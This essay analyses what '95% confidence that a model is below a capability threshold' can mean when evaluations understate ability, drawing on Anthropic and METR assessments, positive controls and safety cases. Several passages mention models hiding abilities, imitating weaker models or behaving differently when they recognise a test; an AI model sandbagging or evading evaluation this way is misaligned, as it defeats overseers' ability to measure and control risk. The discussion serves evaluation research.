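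That low feasibility score supports the finding that the model is below CB-2, but the exercise doesn't show how much of the score is due to the model and how much to its setting. The teams reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributed at least partly to the product and its tools and not necessarily to the model. The highest-rated report came from a team of specialists in these viruses, so the result also depends on the users' expertise. Better tools or more skilled users might have raised the score, but nobody measured by how much. Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around the model's present weaknesses and doubts that this kind of exercise will detect the change in advance. He still thinks this particular improvement is unlikely to have been the decisive one.

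A test can also be too easy to measure the strongest models. In a test of how well models run online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The test appeared to be saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models from stronger ones, which can only make a model look less capable than it is. The test also measured success against simulated people, who may be easier or harder to influence than real ones, so the score could be too high or too low.

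Evidence from outside the test can help. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and said the answers increased its confidence that the measured abilities were not misleading. This is a reason to believe that δ is small, not a measurement of it, and it relies on the developer's answers. A model that researchers had trained to hide a known ability would be closer to a reference mass. The share of that ability that an evaluator's methods recovered would be a direct measurement, though only for abilities hidden in that way.

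Use after release is another source of evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Thousands of users trying many methods are more likely to find hidden abilities than one evaluator, but their results arrive after the developer has decided to release the model.

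### Two assessors and a factor of two

Anthropic and METR disagreed more sharply over the company's next report. In August 2026, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

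The public statement could be true and still misleading. If the central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, Anthropic thought the factor was probably below two. But anyone who also finds a factor above two plausible is well short of 95% confident that it is below two. Readers of the public version could not tell how confident Anthropic was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two organisations differed on this even though METR had read Anthropic's analysis and worked with its data. Random error in the tests can't explain the difference, which came from how each organisation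 weighed the evidence and worded its conclusion.

METR published its own estimate on the same day. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate drew on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which recent growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate.

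| What METR varied or judged | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, with its 95% confidence interval | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Estimates under alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall figures that would not surprise METR | about 1.3 to 3 |

The confidence interval evidently leaves out uncertainty about how to analyse the data, since some reasonable analyses give estimates below its lower end. The rows also correspond roughly to different meanings of an interval. The first assumes one method, the second spans a collection of methods, and the last states a belief. METR gives a percentage only for the first, which leaves out the most uncertainty.

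METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, or because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. The second possibility shows how a shortfall can affect a trend. A constant δ cancels when an evaluator subtracts last year's score from this year's, but a changing δ biases the estimate of progress. Suppose a model's true ability on some index rises from 100 to 110 in a year, while better elicitation reduces the shortfall from 10 to 4. The measured score rises from 90 to 106, so progress looks 60% faster than it was.

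Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research based on the rate of progress. Evaluators would measure progress, establish the usual trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. They would not need to know the size of δ, only that it has stayed about the same. But δ can change as elicitation improves and as tests saturate, and saturation makes progress look slower.

The two organisations also measured somewhat different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's factor of two compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI assistance. METR's main figure, 1.9, compared recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI raised the rate to about 1.7 times the earlier one. Choosing one quantity over the other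 changes the answer by about as much as the difference between "less than two" and "roughly two".

Outsiders can't settle the matter. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

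Testing is meanwhile becoming harder. Two weeks after the assessment, METR published test results for publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes such capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

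## Which reading supports "95% confidence that the model is below the threshold"

Suppose a model solves 30 of an evaluator's 100 tasks, and the threshold is a score of 50%. Only underestimating the model would be dangerous, so the evaluator needs only an upper limit. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points, and the upper 95% limit is 30 + 1.645 × 4.6, or about 37.5%. This is below 50%, so the evaluator reports "95% confidence that the model is below the threshold".

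The 37.5% is an upper limit on the expected score with the evaluator's own method. The threshold applies to capability, θ, which equals that expected score plus the shortfall δ. The calculation leaves out δ, so whether the report is true depends on what "95%" refers to.

### Repeating the test with the same shortfall

On the strict reading, the evaluator's rule must wrongly clear a model at the threshold no more than 5% of the time, whatever the model's shortfall. The evaluator declares a model below the threshold when the upper limit is under 50%, which happens when the model solves 41 or fewer of 100 tasks, or 474 or fewer of 1,000. The table gives the results for a model whose capability is exactly 50%.

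| Shortfall (points) | Wrongly declared below, 100 tasks | Wrongly declared below, 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 24% | 94% |
| 10 | 62% | about 100% |
| 15 | 91% | about 100% |

With a 15-point shortfall, the model's expected score is 35%. A longer test measures that 35% more precisely, which makes the evaluator more likely to conclude that the model is below the threshold. The strict reading therefore can't support the evaluator's claim of 95% confidence unless something limits δ.

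A conditional claim does survive. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that

θ < 37.5% + δ,

and this holds for every value of δ, because the 95% concerns only the expected score. Readers can put in whatever shortfall they find plausible. The right-hand side stays below 50% as long as δ is under 12.5 points. An exact binomial calculation puts the upper limit at 38.4% and the margin at 11.6 points, so "about 12 points" is a fair summary. The technician who claimed that an object weighed less than 100.010 grams, provided the balance read low by no more than 5.4 milligrams, made the same kind of statement. More tasks would widen the margin only a little. If the model still solved 30% of 1,000 tasks, the margin would be 17.6 points, and it can never exceed 20.

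Twelve points is a small allowance compared with some past shortfalls. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. With better tools from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. Evaluators now know to build such tools, so shortfalls that large may be rarer, but the first testers could not have detected theirs from their own results.

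Whether anyone can justify a 12-point limit depends on the kind of danger. Barnett and Thiergart point out that for misuse by people, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers could. Evaluators can have an advantage if they are allowed to test versions without safety training and retrain the model, while the public gets only restricted access. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. For a model that might cause harm on its own, evaluators would have to get close to the most it can do, and nobody has a method for showing that they have.

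An evaluator who can't justify the limit can report that the result is undetermined instead of choosing "below" or "above". *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns object detection by laser sensors, uses the outcome "not determined" when the confidence interval contains the limit. Eurachem, a network for analytical chemistry, has added conditional and inconclusive results to its guidance on whether a sample meets a legal limit.

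For an AI threshold, the evaluator would add an allowance for δ to the upper limit only. With an allowance of 12 points, the model in the example is just below the threshold, at 49.5%, but with 15 points the result is "not determined". The sensor paper also warns that an argument relying on several such verdicts must divide the permitted error among them. A developer who wants 95% confidence in ten threshold findings together needs 99.5% in each, which reduces this model's margin from 12.5 points to about 8.

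The conditions belong in the claim itself. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, argues that a capability claim with no account of how the evaluators elicited the ability is only a claim about a test configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) asks developers to publish their results as lower bounds, with the elicitation conditions. A suitable wording for the strict reading would be:

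"The model solved 30 of 100 tasks with the tools and prompts listed here. Allowing for sampling error at the 95% level, it is below the 50% threshold if this method understates its ability by less than about 12 points."

### What a low score can prove

Some researchers conclude that when a model fails a test, this proves nothing about whether it lacks the ability. Mahran (2026) proves a version of this in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, showing that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. An argument from such tests that a model lacks an ability therefore has to assume that the model cooperated.

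Low scores can still be strong evidence when that assumption holds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) studies tests in which a model gives no harmful answers. With 520 prompts, a model that answers harmfully at a rate of one in 100 would pass by luck 0.5% of the time, and one with a rate of one in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time. To keep the chance of passing below 5%, the evaluator needs 299 prompts for the one-in-100 rate and nearly 3,000 for the one-in-1,000 rate. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones, and the evaluator can calculate beforehand which claim a test will support.

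These figures assume independent trials and describe the rate of harm under one procedure. Kaur stresses that this rate depends on the procedure as well as on the model. Failure to get a harmful answer is evidence of safety only to the extent that the procedure gets harmful answers more often from an unsafe model than from a safe one.

The same reasoning applies to the score of 30. If the method has no shortfall, a model with a capability of 35% is about 2,100 times as likely to score exactly 30 as a model with a capability of 50%, which is very strong evidence that the model is below the threshold. If the method underestimates both models by 15 points, their expected scores are 20% and 35%, and the stronger model is about ten times as likely to score 30. The score is then evidence for the stronger model, which is the possibility the evaluator wanted to rule out.

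Kaur's remedy is a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. Suppose an older model solves 50% of such tasks with the best known methods, and the evaluator's own method gets 46% from it on 1,000 tasks. The method's shortfall is then about 4 points, with an upper 95% limit just under 7, which is within the 12 points the claim allows. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report how often their procedure finds the ability.

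A control can expose a bad method, which rerunning the test cannot do, but it doesn't show that the method works on a new model. The new model may need tools that the old one could not have used, or it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The "best methods anyone has found" may also miss some of the control's capability, in which case its true value is above 50%.

Kaur also warns against counting too many trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start from the beginning. Likewise, running 100 tasks with one set of tools gives 100 observations of the expected score but only one of the shortfall.

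### A success rate over many decisions

On the second reading, the 95% is a success rate over a population that the evaluator would have to specify. The population could be many evaluators testing one model, many models tested by one evaluator, or many past findings by all evaluators. Each has a difficulty that the collection of balances did not have.

The biases of different balances average about zero after correction, but evaluators' shortfalls all have the same sign, so the average result of many evaluators settles below the model's capability. If 20 evaluators test a model at the threshold and all miss the same 15 points, about 18 of them will declare it below the threshold. Evaluators who use the same published tools and have similar access and time limits could easily share much of their shortfall.

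Anterola and colleagues sensibly recommend that companies adopt a common minimum threshold and a shared measurement procedure, because outsiders can't compare or check the companies' internal tests. A shared procedure would make models comparable, but it would also give every company the same blind spots, so matching results from ten companies would be little stronger evidence than a result from one. The advantage is that researchers would have only one method to test against better ones. This tradeoff seems worthwhile as long as someone keeps trying to improve on the shared method.

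Findings about successive models are also linked. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2, its higher weapons threshold, partly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The comparison is reasonable, but if Anthropic underestimated Mythos 5.1, it probably underestimated Opus 5.5 too. The two findings are likely to be right or wrong together, so they should not count as two independent successes.

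The most useful population would be developers' past findings that a model was below a threshold. Researchers could retest those models with the best methods found since and count how many findings still hold. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such findings are correct, they would need 59 independent findings with no mistakes, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, note that no track record yet exists even for forecasts of what future models will be able to do, and that few generations of models may remain to build one. Better methods will also keep appearing, so a finding that has held so far may later prove wrong.

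Even a long record can mislead if most of the models in it were far from the threshold. The 2012 international guide to checking whether products meet a requirement, distributed by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distinguishes the assurance needed for a single item from the average confidence needed over many. It also assumes that the laboratory has corrected every significant systematic effect it recognises. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) describes the two corresponding risks. The specific consumer's risk is the probability that a particular item fails the requirement, given its reading. The global consumer's risk is the unconditional probability that an item fails the requirement and the test accepts it.

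Suppose 200 models go through a test, ten of them are above the threshold, and the test clears all 200. The global risk is 5%, although the test has missed every dangerous model. A regulator who asked only for a 95% success rate would be satisfied. The record has to cover models close to the threshold, and the wording should say so:

"Evaluators using this method have declared N models below a threshold when their scores were within 20 points of it. Later testing with better methods has overturned k of those findings."

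Nobody can fill in N and k yet, so this reading can't support the evaluator's sentence today.

### A degree of belief about the shortfall

On the third reading, the evaluator states a probability for this model, which requires a distribution of belief about δ. The exponential distribution is a simple choice because it allows only positive values and makes large shortfalls less likely than small ones. If we ignore sampling error, the model is below the threshold when δ is less than 20 points, which has probability 1 − e^(−20/m), where m is the mean shortfall. The table also gives the result with sampling error included, and with the exponential replaced by the right-hand half of a normal curve, which makes very large shortfalls rarer.

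| Mean shortfall (points) | Exponential | Exponential, with sampling error | Half-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 92% | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 86% | 85% | 89% |

Sampling error, the only thing the original calculation measured, changes the answer by one or two points, while the assumed mean changes it by about 12 points. At a mean of 8 points, the claim reaches 95% under one of two ordinary-looking curves but not the other. With the exponential distribution and sampling error included, the mean has to be about 6 points or less for the claim to reach 95%.

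The evaluator can't tell from the score of 30 which row is right. Experience with other models helps a little, and suggests that these curves make large misses too unlikely. An exponential distribution with a mean of 8 points puts the probability of a gap of at least 66 points, the size of the first jump in the Naptime example, at about one in 4,000. If the evaluator assumes an ordinary shortfall with a mean of 5 points, the probability that the model is below the threshold is 98%. It falls to 92% if the evaluator gives that assumption a 90% chance and leaves a 10% chance that the test missed something important, with a mean shortfall of 40 points.

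Drug regulation gives an example of using such beliefs while still checking how often they would lead to mistakes. In draft guidance of January 2026, summarised in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the US drug regulator, the FDA, accepts Bayesian methods as the main analysis in a trial. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, takes the guidance's central message to be that companies must justify their priors, state their criteria for success, and work out in advance how the design would perform, often by simulation. *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists several options, including setting the Bayesian criterion to keep a conventional false-positive rate, such as 2.5%.

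An AI evaluator could similarly assume that the shortfall follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 points. The probability that the model is below the threshold is then at least 95% when it solves 32 tasks or fewer. For a model that is really at 50%, this rule gives a wrong finding about 0.02% of the time if there is no shortfall, 6% of the time if the shortfall is 10 points, and 30% of the time if it is 15. Averaged over the evaluator's own distribution, the rate is about 5%. The rule is much safer than declaring every model that solves 41 or fewer tasks below the threshold, and readers who expect a larger shortfall can see from these rates how often it would be wrong.

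The comparison with medicine is limited. Random assignment in a drug trial removes many of the constant differences between the groups, so a simulation can reproduce most of what matters. Capability tests have no equivalent way to remove δ, and any rule will look good in a simulation that assumes a small shortfall.

A statement of belief should show how much it depends on the assumption:

"We expect our tests to understate this model's ability by about 5 points on average, for the reasons given here, so we put the probability that it is below the threshold at 97%. If the average understatement were 10 points, the probability would be 85%."

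### Is a number nobody can check worth having?

Developers would normally use a threshold finding inside a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a case arguing that a model could not cause serious harm through cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts. They thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the claims.

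The doubts can be added up even when the components depend on each other, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. In the example of 30 solved tasks, an evaluator who wants 95% confidence overall could allow 2.5% for sampling error and 2.5% for the shortfall. The upper limit on the expected score then rises to 39%, which is 11 points below the 50% threshold, and the evaluator must be 97.5% sure that the shortfall δ is smaller than that. If the evaluator's belief about δ is exponential, its mean can be no more than about 3 points, compared with 6 in the full calculation. These two allowances use up the whole 5%, so there is none left for doubts about whether the tasks resemble the dangerous activity or whether 50% is the right place for the threshold.

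A serious objection to these numbers is that nobody can check a probability for δ, yet a figure such as 97% looks like a measurement. Readers may remember the figure and forget the assumption. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, and they report that the creators of the method they used recommend such figures mainly for less critical systems.

To make the numbers less subjective, they had language models act as a panel of experts estimating probabilities, ran the procedure ten times, and reported the average and the spread. This makes an estimate reproducible and its reasoning easier to inspect. But a small spread can easily make the estimate look precise, and it is little evidence of accuracy if the models share a mistaken view.

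The reply is that the developer has to decide anyway, and any decision implies a probability. Under Kaur's rule, release is worthwhile only if the probability that the model is dangerous is below 1/(1 + L), where L is the harm from releasing a dangerous model divided by the harm from delaying a safe one. A 95% standard is therefore right when L is 19. If a mistaken release is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, the standard should be about 99%.

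A developer who accepts that 100-fold ratio and releases the model in the example is acting as if the mean shortfall were below about 3.7 points, assuming an exponential distribution. The decision implies this limit whether or not anyone writes it down, and working it out lets colleagues dispute it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that the evidence regulators require should depend on how severe and reversible an error would be and on the available alternatives, and that action can sometimes be justified without a single established explanation.

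I find the reply convincing about decisions but much less so about publication. A developer needs some view of δ to make a decision, and one option is to treat "not determined" as a reason for stronger safeguards. But that doesn't mean the public should be given only "97%". A reader who sees "safe to release only if our tests miss less than about 4 points on average" has the same information and can tell where to disagree.

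### Regulators, developers and auditors

A success rate over decisions suits a regulator best, because a regulator judges many models from many companies and cares about how many dangerous ones get through. Only a regulator could collect the record, by requiring companies to report their scores, methods and later corrections in one format. Until that record exists, the regulator can apply the same allowance for the shortfall to everyone. With an allowance of 15 points, a model would have to solve 27 or fewer of the 100 tasks to count as below the threshold, so the one that solved 30 would not. The 15 points do not come from statistical theory, and the guide that OIML distributes treats acceptance limits as business or policy decisions that depend on the consequences of error.

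A developer deciding on one release faces one model with one shortfall. A success rate over other companies' models is only background information, and a rate over repetitions of its own test doesn't help if every repetition is missing the same tool. The developer needs a degree of belief, weighed against the consequences of both mistakes. But it also wants the release to go ahead, which could bias that belief. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people with the opposite aim, including outsiders, look for weaknesses in the argument. These people could also set the distribution for δ, preferably before anyone has seen the score.

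The conditional claim suits an auditor, who can check it without sharing the developer's beliefs or waiting for a long record. The auditor can separately examine the sampling calculation, the list of methods, the result of any positive control, and the reasons for thinking that the shortfall is under 12 points. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulation should require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, outside experts to review them, and development to stop if the justification is inadequate.

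The auditor can also try to disprove the condition directly. If another method raises the model's expected score from 30% to 43%, the shortfall was at least 13 points and the finding no longer stands, even though 43% is still below the threshold. If the auditor tries for a month and gets no more than 33%, the condition becomes more credible. How much more depends on how good the auditor is at finding hidden abilities, which a positive control would also help to measure.

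Finally, an auditor can question the person who signs the decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers show they can explain, challenge and revise the argument they rely on, and that they list what they don't understand. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried their tests on real decision-makers. For the model that solved 30 tasks, an auditor could usefully ask what the signer would do if the shortfall turned out to be 15 points.
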